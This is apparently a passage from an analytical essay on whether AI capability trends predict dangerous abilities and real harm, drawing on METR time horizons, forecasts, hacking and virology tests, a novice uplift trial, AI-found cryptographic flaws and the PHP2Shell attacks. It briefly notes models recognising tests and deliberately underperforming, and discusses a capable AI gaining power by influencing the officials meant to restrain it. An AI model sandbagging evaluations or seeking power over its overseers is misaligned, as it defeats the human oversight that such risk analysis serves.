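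The last objection is weaker against the reply from trends than against an intelligence explosion. Steady gains on an ability scale have repeatedly doubled time horizons, so "intelligence" can grow slowly while what a model can do grows quickly. The reply only requires the existing trend to last until models become dangerously capable, and Thorstad's arguments apply much less to the next two years than to the next twenty.

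### The forecasting record

METR's first projection has been too slow. In March 2025, METR predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month. A working month is about 167 hours, a little over two doublings from 40 hours. A model would reach that length in early 2028 at the old rate, or in the summer of 2027 at the new rate, roughly two years or more before the five years are up.

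Cotra's first forecast for 2026 was too low, and her revised one so far looks too high. On 14 January she predicted that the longest horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. She had started from the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, and raised the number because growth might be faster. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too conservative. She raised it to more than 100 hours. As of November the figure was about 40, so her first forecast was too low by less than one doubling, and the revised one is so far too high by more than one. METR changed its tasks in the meantime, which makes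 the comparison less exact, but the episode illustrates how a forecaster can overreact to a single surprising model.

The type of task matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicted hours or days. These figures do not contradict METR's 40 hours, and quoting a horizon without the task and success rate can make the forecasters seem to disagree more than they do.

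Forecasts of AI's effect on AI research have mostly been too low. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates of doubling times had been shorter than METR's original figure, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are rarely considered cautious, was also too low. In the project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that METR's findings imply a speed-up by a factor of 1.7 due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance.

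AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the group had moved its dates again, and all its forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Their extrapolations from different quantities gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods depend on the same reported speed-up or on Anthropic's data about itself.

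Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should not be able to guess the direction of their next revision. A string of revisions towards earlier dates therefore suggests that the forecasters had been overlooking some of the evidence. It may also mean that they influence one another.

Forecasts in large surveys have also moved earlier, though they started from much later dates. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. The median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Question wording alone can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. They also note that too few of the field's forecasts have come due to show whose dates to trust.

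That survey's 2047 and the AI Futures Project's 2027 differ partly because they are forecasts of different milestones, since an AI could do AI research superbly and still be worse than people at plumbing. But the project also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Prediction markets and models based on compute trends fall in between, with central estimates in the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues. The surveyed researchers answered in 2023, more than a year before METR published its first time horizons.

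## Whether high scores mean dangerous abilities outside the tests

Suppose the trend continues and, in 2028, some model succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a professional a year. That result would directly measure only performance on software tasks. The third premise of the reply links it to dangerous abilities outside the tests, such as breaking into a defended network or guiding an amateur through making a virus. Whether that link holds depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure. The average score may rise without the dangerous skill improving, and a model that shows a skill in a test may lack it in ordinary work.

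### From an average to a single skill

An average is easier to forecast than its parts because errors about the parts tend to cancel. A forecaster might predict when AI will master each of 100 skills and typically miss each date by a year. If those errors are independent, the forecaster will typically miss the average date by only about five weeks (a year divided by the square root of 100). Real errors are partly shared, since a chip shortage would delay every skill at once, so real averages are less predictable than that. But someone who fears one particular skill still faces a typical error of a year.

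In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes accurately predicting the model's final loss, a measure of its average error in predicting text, from training runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. On one reasoning task, however, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the pattern, so extending the earlier trend would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

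The Epoch Capabilities Index models a score as depending on the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. The trend gives the capability, but nobody knows the difficulty of a dangerous task that no model has attempted. If an analyst could estimate that difficulty only to within 15 points, the date when models could do the task would be uncertain by about six months either way at the recent pace of 29 points a year. That uncertainty is tolerable, but the estimate assumes that the dangerous skill lies on the same scale as the tested ones, and some skills clearly don't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, when the best software horizons were already above two hours. Even within software, OpenAI found on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, that a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, although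 price should roughly reflect the hours involved.

Bengio and colleagues call this unevenness "jagged" and note that systems that can answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science still struggle to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. The second weakness matters more here, because most routes to a catastrophe have many steps. Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the job 1% of the time. At 95% per step it completes 36% of jobs, and at 99% it completes 82%. Someone who tests only the whole job will see almost no successes for years and then a sudden rise, even though each step improved gradually, so a sceptic can't infer much from repeated failures at the whole job.

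### How far tests overstate real work

The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. A lot of human work is none of these. Companies can also train models on tasks like METR's, so scores could rise quickly while performance on other work rises slowly.

The most direct evidence comes from the companies that build the models. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

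A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed on 18 November. According to Faisal, OpenAI reported that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks. Udinmwen gives some of the figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). They finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The two reports are compatible, since a system that can do some well-defined jobs of several days may still fail at most ordinary jobs that take an afternoon.

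Google's evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its October safety and security report on that model, Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was taking over some parts of the work, but people were still involved.

Naam, an author and investor, compared time horizons from the two companies' internal work with horizons projected from benchmarks. The internal data come from how employees use AI on the job. Employees who give a task to an agent don't normally also time themselves doing it, so the human times are probably estimates. Naam got the benchmark horizons by converting the models' scores on the capability index into METR horizons. All the figures are for an 80% success rate.

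| Projected horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Converted from the index scores of the same models | 33 | 41 |
| Original "AI 2027" scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Converted for the leading edge of AI on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

The bottom row implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Faisal also gives nine minutes for Google but an "adjusted" 16 for OpenAI. The top row is the fairest test of benchmarks because it compares each model with itself. The bottom row also includes how far the best models lead the ones whose work the companies measured.

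One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the capability index may not be the ideal measure. Errors in the index alone could hardly produce a gap this large. At 29 points a year and a doubling every 3.6 months, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about nine points. The index would have to be off by 44 points to produce a factor of 33, which is more than twice the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The choice of an 80% success rate is a bigger weakness. Jonas Moss calculated that METR's 80% horizons are too long by a factor of about ten. If Naam's converted horizons contain the same error, the gap shrinks from a factor of 33 to about three, and most of the original gap would come from METR's curve rather than from a difference between tests and work.

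Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of its competitors. That could explain part of the bottom row but not the top row, which contains only OpenAI's and Google's own models. Naam says he used little if any Anthropic data because the company has not published figures of the same detail and quality, and he calls its redactions to METR's assessment irresponsible. Anthropic's agents may do much better at real work, but outsiders have no comparable way to check.

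The remaining objection is that some tasks are impossible, because employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could do or leave out information that the agent needs. Such tasks lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. If 12% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 91% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. On a curve shaped like METR's, with the slope used earlier (β of 0.6), that would cut the 80% horizon to about a third of its true length and the 50% horizon by only about a quarter. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon.

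The 50% horizon is therefore better for comparison. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on real work. METR's figure for recent models was about 40 hours. If the agents ran on similar models, the tests overstated the length of real work they could do by a factor of about 20. That factor doesn't depend on the capability index or on METR's 80% horizons, and a modest share of impossible tasks would barely change it. So the gap is real, even if 33 and 41 are unreliable measures of its size.

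The gap's effect on a forecast depends on whether it stays constant. A constant gap of between 20 and 40 times, or four to five doublings, would only delay a dangerous ability. AI would reach any given horizon in real work 16 to 19 months after reaching it in the tests at the new rate, or two and a half to three years after at the old one.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be more serious for the extrapolators. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did, and Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. But METR's 3.6-month doubling time would lengthen test horizons only 2.2-fold in those four months, which could not triple the gap even if the internal horizon had not grown. Part of the widening must therefore come from a steeper projection. OpenAI also reported in September that researchers were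 giving agents increasingly complex tasks and that agents were succeeding more often. A three-hour task in October may have been harder than a three-hour task in June, so the internal horizon may understate the agents' improvement. Four months of data can't settle whether the gap is growing, but the internal horizon is the right series to watch.

### Work that needs judgement

In its November update, METR tried out some of the work that its older tasks had left out. One task, set by Kinniment and colleagues, was to design new AI evaluations, and accounts of the result differ. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review. Faisal writes that none was good enough for METR to use, and the summary of his article makes the stronger claim that no model cleared the bar. Yet both accounts also report that Claude Opus 5.5 reached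 a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. The most likely explanation is that METR set the bar somewhat lower than its standard for adopting a design. If so, the best model improved a good deal in a year but still produced no design that METR would use.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had included a similar exercise, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in its predeployment evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. The exercise is based on a dataset of rated arguments. Researchers can compare a model with such ratings when there is no answer key, although a model that disagrees with the raters isn't always wrong.

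These results don't yet make a trend. There are few judgement tasks, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify." Two verbal grades a year apart have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Predictions that judgement will improve as fast as coding, or that it will stay where it is, are both guesses.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026, Epoch AI tested the judgement of six recent models on tasks drawn from its staff's work. It graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They did better at analysing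 a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

The most informative result for the third premise is the 17-point difference between the two leading models at ordinary office research, because they roughly tie on Epoch's capability index. This suggests that the index is a loose guide to how either model would do at something as specialised as designing a pathogen. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that bias would judge its own plans poorly, which would hinder it in any long project, including a harmful one.

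### Testing the dangerous ability directly

Extrapolators can accept all of this evidence and still have a good answer. If researchers can test for a dangerous ability directly and plot the results over time, nobody has to infer it from a general score. They would still have to infer from a hacking test that a model can hack real systems, but that is a much smaller step than inferring it from an average of mathematics, coding and science questions.

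The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives models hacking tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete unassisted was doubling roughly every eight months. Models completed half of the apprentice-level tasks on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model able to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years' experience. The eight-month doubling time is close to METR's long-run figure of seven months, so a forecaster who had applied the general trend to hacking would have been about right. This agreement is less impressive than it would be for an unrelated skill, because METR's own tasks include some on cybersecurity.

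A test network is easier to attack than a real one, where defenders may notice an intruder and respond. But the gap between tests and office work is a poor guide to the size of this difference, because models lag most where success is hard to check, and in much of hacking it is easy to check whether an attempt worked. Attackers also don't need an 80% success rate if failed attempts use few resources and go unnoticed. A program that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. But Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs tended to either all succeed or all fail, which suggests that attempts on one target are not independent, so an attacker would gain more from trying many different targets.

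Biology has direct tests too. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology labs, many with images. Each question offers several statements, and the person or model must select all the correct ones and no others. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 44% and outscored 94% of the experts on questions in their own fields.

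This is strong evidence that AI can give advice that people previously had to get from an experienced colleague, but weaker evidence that AI lets anyone make a virus. The test gives the model a well-posed question, while a beginner in the lab may not notice which detail matters or be able to tell a good answer from a bad one. Feedback is also much slower than in programming. A failed cell culture may take days to become apparent, and the cause may stay unclear. Only trials with beginners can show how much the advice helps them.

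Direct tests can also understate an ability if the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, or if its developer trained it to avoid dangerous topics. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A low score is therefore less conclusive than a high one, since a model can't easily score well without having the ability.

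### Cryptography in 2026

There is evidence from outside the tests for one dangerous ability, finding weaknesses in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which Anthropic published on 28 July 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a method for making digital signatures that are meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving 128 bits to 64 would reduce the work to its square root. The model took 60 hours, and its usage cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July, according to PostQuantum.com.

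The attack demonstrates capability on a real problem. Anthropic could not have trained the model on the answer, because nobody knew it, and experts had already looked for weaknesses in HAWK and missed this one. The attack harmed nobody, since no one had deployed HAWK. It also doesn't show how much the model could have done without the researcher. Estimating the model's success rate would require knowing how many other systems it had tried and failed to break.

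On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, from the news site The Record.

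AI can now find flaws in cryptography that people rely on, as well as in a design still under review. Two companies found such flaws separately, which makes a lucky accident less likely. The severity of the flaws is much harder to judge from outside. The companies and the British agency see no immediate threat to the public, and the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The flaws also don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, but both companies have brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

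Sceptics who wanted a demonstration of capability in this field now have one, so they can accept that the ability exists without relying on a projection. The general capability charts would not have shown when to expect it. METR's scale ranks tasks by how long they take humans, and no one knows how long a person would need to break a cipher that experts have failed to break. Both companies also made their discoveries while testing unreleased models.

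## Whether dangerous abilities lead to harm

The fourth premise of the reply from trends is that dangerous capability brings a substantial chance of severe harm. This needs its own argument, as the cryptographic flaws that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026 show. The ability to find them was real, but nobody has reported any damage from it. The companies kept their methods secret, and a criminal group with the same ability would have behaved differently.

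### From an ability to a harm

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "long causal chain" between gains in capability and effects on society. For deliberate misuse, the chain has at least four links. A model with the dangerous ability must exist. Someone who wants to do harm must have access to it. That person must get past the model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests and the company's monitoring of accounts. The attempt must then overcome outside defences such as software updates, police work and vaccines. An AI system acting on its own already has access to its abilities, so the second link then depends on the system's motives.

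Narayanan and Kapoor expect more from defences against attacks than from safeguards in the model. Their example, which the AI Futures Project quotes, is phishing, the use of emails to trick people into giving up passwords. A model would need a lot of information about its user to tell whether a request for a persuasive email was innocent. Email filters and browser warnings don't need that information, because they act when the attack arrives.

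A capability trend measures only whether a model with dangerous abilities exists, and it does so imperfectly. It gives little information about who can use the model, since a company can keep its best model to itself or let anyone download it. Benchmark scores and time horizons also don't measure how many people want to release a pathogen, how often safety filters fail, or how quickly hospitals would notice an outbreak.

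Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that in a given year there is a 90% chance that a model capable of a certain attack exists. If it does, there is a 50% chance that someone with access tries to misuse it, a 20% chance that the attempt gets past the safeguards, and a 10% chance that it then overcomes the defences. The chance of harm that year is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.009,

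or just under 1%. A sceptic who doubts the trend and cuts the 0.9 to 0.5 gets 0.005. An extrapolator who is certain of the trend gets 0.01. Their whole quarrel about capability changes the answer by a factor of two.

The other three numbers could each be off by a factor of ten. If defences let through 1% of attempts instead of 10%, the chance of harm falls to 0.09%, and if they let everything through, it rises to 9%. If all three numbers are ten times too high, the chance is 0.0009%. If all three are too low, it could be as high as 90%. Measuring the capability trend more accurately would barely narrow that range.

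This conclusion depends on starting from a 0.9 probability that the capability will arrive. For someone who starts from one in a thousand, the trend is the most important evidence there is, because it could raise the answer several hundredfold.

### Dependence and repeated attempts

Someone who extrapolates from capability trends can reply that the four numbers are not independent. Multiplying them is valid only if each is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold, so the 20% must be the chance of getting past safeguards with a model good enough for the attack. People usually base such estimates on their experience with weaker models. A more capable model might help its user get around the safeguards or find flaws in previously adequate defences. If those two chances rose to 50% and 40%, the product would be 0.09, ten times the original figure, and the rise in capability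 would have caused the whole increase.

Capability trends can be evidence about safeguards and defences, though they don't measure them. The trends don't show whether safeguards and defences will get stronger or weaker, because defenders use the same models. A company can use a better model to screen requests, and a software firm can use one to find flaws in its own code before anyone else does.

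Repeated attempts also raise the total risk. If the model exists and the other three conditions are drawn again each year, a 1% annual chance of success becomes about an 18% chance of at least one success over 20 years and 63% over a century. Sceptics who dismiss a 1% risk as small are often considering only a single year.

Those figures are too high if the same obstacle stops everyone. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the safeguards have a weakness anyone can exploit, and that otherwise nobody can get through. The total chance is then about 13% over 20 years, and it can never exceed 20%, however often people try. The same applies to an AI system acting on its own. A company may run thousands of copies of a model, but the copies share whatever motives training gave them, so they represent far fewer than thousands of independent chances. Defenders may also learn from each failed attempt,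 as may attackers.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The chain also holds only if access to a capable model makes a person able to carry out the attack. The best public test of this in biology is a randomized trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial measured uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI help than without it.

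Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, which means building a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

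The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) succeeded. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the difference was not statistically significant.

The AI group did somewhat better on the secondary outcomes. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Success rates did not differ significantly on any other task. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher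 completion rate on 21 of them.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pooled results from all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a typical similar task outside the trial, the estimate was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

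The result counts against inferring large uplift from test scores, since the available models included OpenAI's o3, which had outscored 94% of expert virologists on written questions. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others would complete the core sequence, and both figures were far too high. But the predicted ratio, 2.25, lies within the confidence interval. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect.

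The trial also leaves open what later models can do. Participants got access to GPT-5 only partway through, and METR's estimate of the longest time horizon has since risen about 17-fold. Whether newer models would help more depends largely on why people failed. In DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Working out sequences and choosing materials are desk tasks, and Hong and colleagues note that newer models specialised in biology make far fewer such errors. Other difficulties were manual or visual, such as keeping cells free of contamination or seeing whether they were healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and benchmark trends don't show when chatbots will teach manual skills better than videos do.

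The participants may also have used the models badly. After four hours of training, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. The trial was easier in some ways than a real attack, since it supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately. It also tested only beginners, and a trained biologist might have benefited more from the models.

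Five novices completed the core sequence without AI. If the pooled estimate is right, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 8.7%, or from 66 to 87 of every thousand people who tried. Whether those 21 extra successes would lead to harm depends on how many people would try and what else would stop them, which an uplift trial can't show.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

One case from software involves both a serious capability and real attackers. The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. In August 2026, a review by AI companies drew attention to two flaws in it, later nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that a 2024 audit had already found signs of one of them. PHP's small security team knew of no way to take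 over a server with that flaw and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months.

The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, released emergency fixes on 21 October. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day. OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. That is only partly reassuring, because Amazon found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to a log of reports kept by Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*.

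Mass exploitation did not follow. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. The security firm GreyNoise had counted about 209,000 attempts by 28 October, of which only two had succeeded, both against its own vulnerable decoys (*PHP2SHELL Activity 2026*, 2026). Another firm, Palo Alto Networks, withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

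The security company Dream later found that an attacker, probably Chinese, had combined PHP2Shell with a flaw in Linux to take full control of firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a network. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) gives the number of compromised firewalls as 24, including two that appeared to belong to a US government-affiliated organisation. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports 25 servers, three of them in that organisation. The attacker extracted passwords and, Dream believes, probably still has access to the organisation's internal network. The US cybersecurity agency declined to comment on Dream's findings.

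The attacker started with about 19,000 firewalls and narrowed them down to 240 that matched a particular software version and four chosen countries. The attacker took over 24 of those, a success rate of 10%. GreyNoise's figure was about one in 100,000. An average over all attempts, most of them crude, is therefore a poor guide to what a prepared attacker can do.

AI seems to have helped the attacker too. Dream found Anthropic's Claude Code installed on the attacker's machines, along with a hacking tool set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The Hacker News adds that the style of nearly 40 scripts suggested AI had helped write them. None of this shows how much difference AI made, since a skilled group might have done the same without it, perhaps more slowly.

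The ability existed, and people with access to it were willing to misuse it within days. After that, mainly defences, and partly luck, limited the harm. The luck was that these flaws were hard to exploit, because an attack usually has to be tailored to the exact configuration of its target. The next flaws may be easier to exploit. SC Media UK also reports that Trail of Bits, a security firm, built an exploit that its chief executive said worked against ordinary server configurations. The firm didn't publish it.

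On 3 December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted, which would make little sense to ask if attackers had taken over a large share of the world's websites. The case is good evidence that a dangerous capability need not lead to catastrophe, at least where defenders learn of it first and can release a fix within hours. It is weaker evidence about biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update.

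### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor have a more general reason to expect a gap between ability and harm. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into "capability and power". Capability is what a system can do, and power is the ability to change one's environment. They hold that power is what matters for AI's effects. A model that is very good at hacking but has no network connection has high capability and almost no power. People decide how much power to give a system when they connect it to a bank account, a laboratory or a weapon, so they can intervene at many points after the capability exists.

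*AI as Normal Technology* gives little weight to the prospect of AI improving itself because, it argues, many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, in laws, institutions and access to physical things, and a better technical design cannot remove them. It concedes in a footnote that its whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

The AI Futures Project thinks the distinction obscures more than it explains. It accepts that close comparisons of intelligence are messy, and that nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein. But it argues that Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and that ignoring this would lead to bad predictions about both. On this view, a sufficiently capable system would obtain power, for example by influencing the officials meant to restrain it.

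The disagreement is partly about particular skills. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If it did, capability would turn into power much more easily than they expect. The AI Futures Project replies that the best people far exceed the average at these skills, so there is no reason to put the limit of either at the human level. That is a fair reason to doubt the prediction, but it doesn't show that persuasion has no limit, or that a persuasive system could overcome every external obstacle.

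For systems near human level, the distinction between dangerous abilities and harm holds up well. The AI companies that reviewed PHP knew of a way to break into servers for at least two months, and they reported it to the people who could fix it rather than exploiting it. Neither side has observed the vastly superior systems that the AI Futures Project has in mind.

### How quickly people adopt AI

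If power comes from use, the speed of adoption matters as much as the speed of invention. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous. They collected about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection. Most used simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor see safety as a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will behave in use. One tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add to the delay.

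The AI Futures Project replies that this evidence comes from the most cautious organisations, while the most aggressive adopters determine the pace of adoption. A hospital may spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It adds that its scenario depends mainly on adoption by the AI laboratories, the government and the military. It says the laboratories face little regulation and know how to use their own products.

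Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures by arguing that "deployment is not diffusion". Making a tool available to millions of people takes a day, but those people then have to learn to use it and organisations have to rearrange their work. They note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% in 2023. The 12% and 76% figures count different uses, so they need not conflict. Neither measures how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment, which is what would matter for harm.

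Newer evidence supports each side on a different issue. METR judged that AI probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which fits the AI Futures Project's claim about the laboratories. Hong and colleagues' trial fits Narayanan and Kapoor's point about the gap between access and use. Everyone in the AI group had the same models for eight weeks, but participants exchanged anywhere from almost no text to 1.4 million tokens with them.

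For misuse, it matters more who bears the consequences of a mistake. A hospital is careful because an error could kill a patient and lead to a lawsuit, but an attacker has no such reason to wait. One of the two government-linked firewalls in Dream's report crashed during the attack and never came back online, and the attacker kept working on the other. Narayanan and Kapoor explain why an AI system is unlikely to be running a power station soon, which reduces the risk from accidents and from systems that act against their users. Their argument is much less reassuring about people who want to cause damage.

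Slow adoption can even make misuse worse if the defenders are the slow ones. PHP's developers left a known flaw unrepaired from 2024 until AI companies warned about it, then took about two more months to release a fix. The fixes covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, but the firewalls that Dream examined were running version 8.0.30, so their owners had to wait for the manufacturer. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and so warns that defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree, since they have long called for stronger defences, but the caution that keeps untested models out of hospitals can also delay overdue firewall repairs.

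## What warhead counts show about nuclear risk

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the start of 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Anyone who gives AI trends the same standing as a warhead count is relying on the trust people place in figures like this one. The figure largely deserves that trust, but it is an estimate, and the most frightening claims about nuclear war depend on much more than the number of warheads.

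### How analysts count warheads

Most nuclear-armed governments keep their warhead numbers secret. Only the United States, Britain and France have ever declared the size of their stockpiles, as SIPRI noted in 2021. Outside analysts therefore combine budget documents, treaty declarations, satellite images, officials' statements and occasional leaks to estimate warhead counts.

Analysts commonly count launchers and then estimate how many warheads each one carries. Russia has 13 ballistic missile submarines with 16 missiles each. Kristensen and Korda estimate that these would carry 928 warheads if fully loaded. But they assume that two of the submarines are in refit without weapons, and that Russia put fewer warheads on the remaining missiles to stay within New START, a 2010 treaty with the United States. That leaves about 704 deployed at sea. Satellite images can confirm the number of submarines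 but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. New START data used to help analysts estimate warheads per missile, but the two countries stopped releasing it in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

Estimates of a state's plutonium and highly enriched uranium give an upper limit on how many warheads it has, but it may have built far fewer. People who assume that Israel has turned all its material into weapons often arrive at 200 to 400 warheads. SIPRI also considers leaked intelligence and Israel's forces and strategy, and it estimates 90. North Korea may have enough material for at least 90 warheads, but Kristensen and Korda think it has assembled about 60.

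Official statements about other countries' weapons need checking too. SIPRI warns that a military agency may exaggerate an adversary's arsenal to persuade lawmakers to increase its budget. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia's stockpile held about 4,600 warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimate 4,400, a difference of about 200, which is nearly as large as the entire British arsenal of 225.

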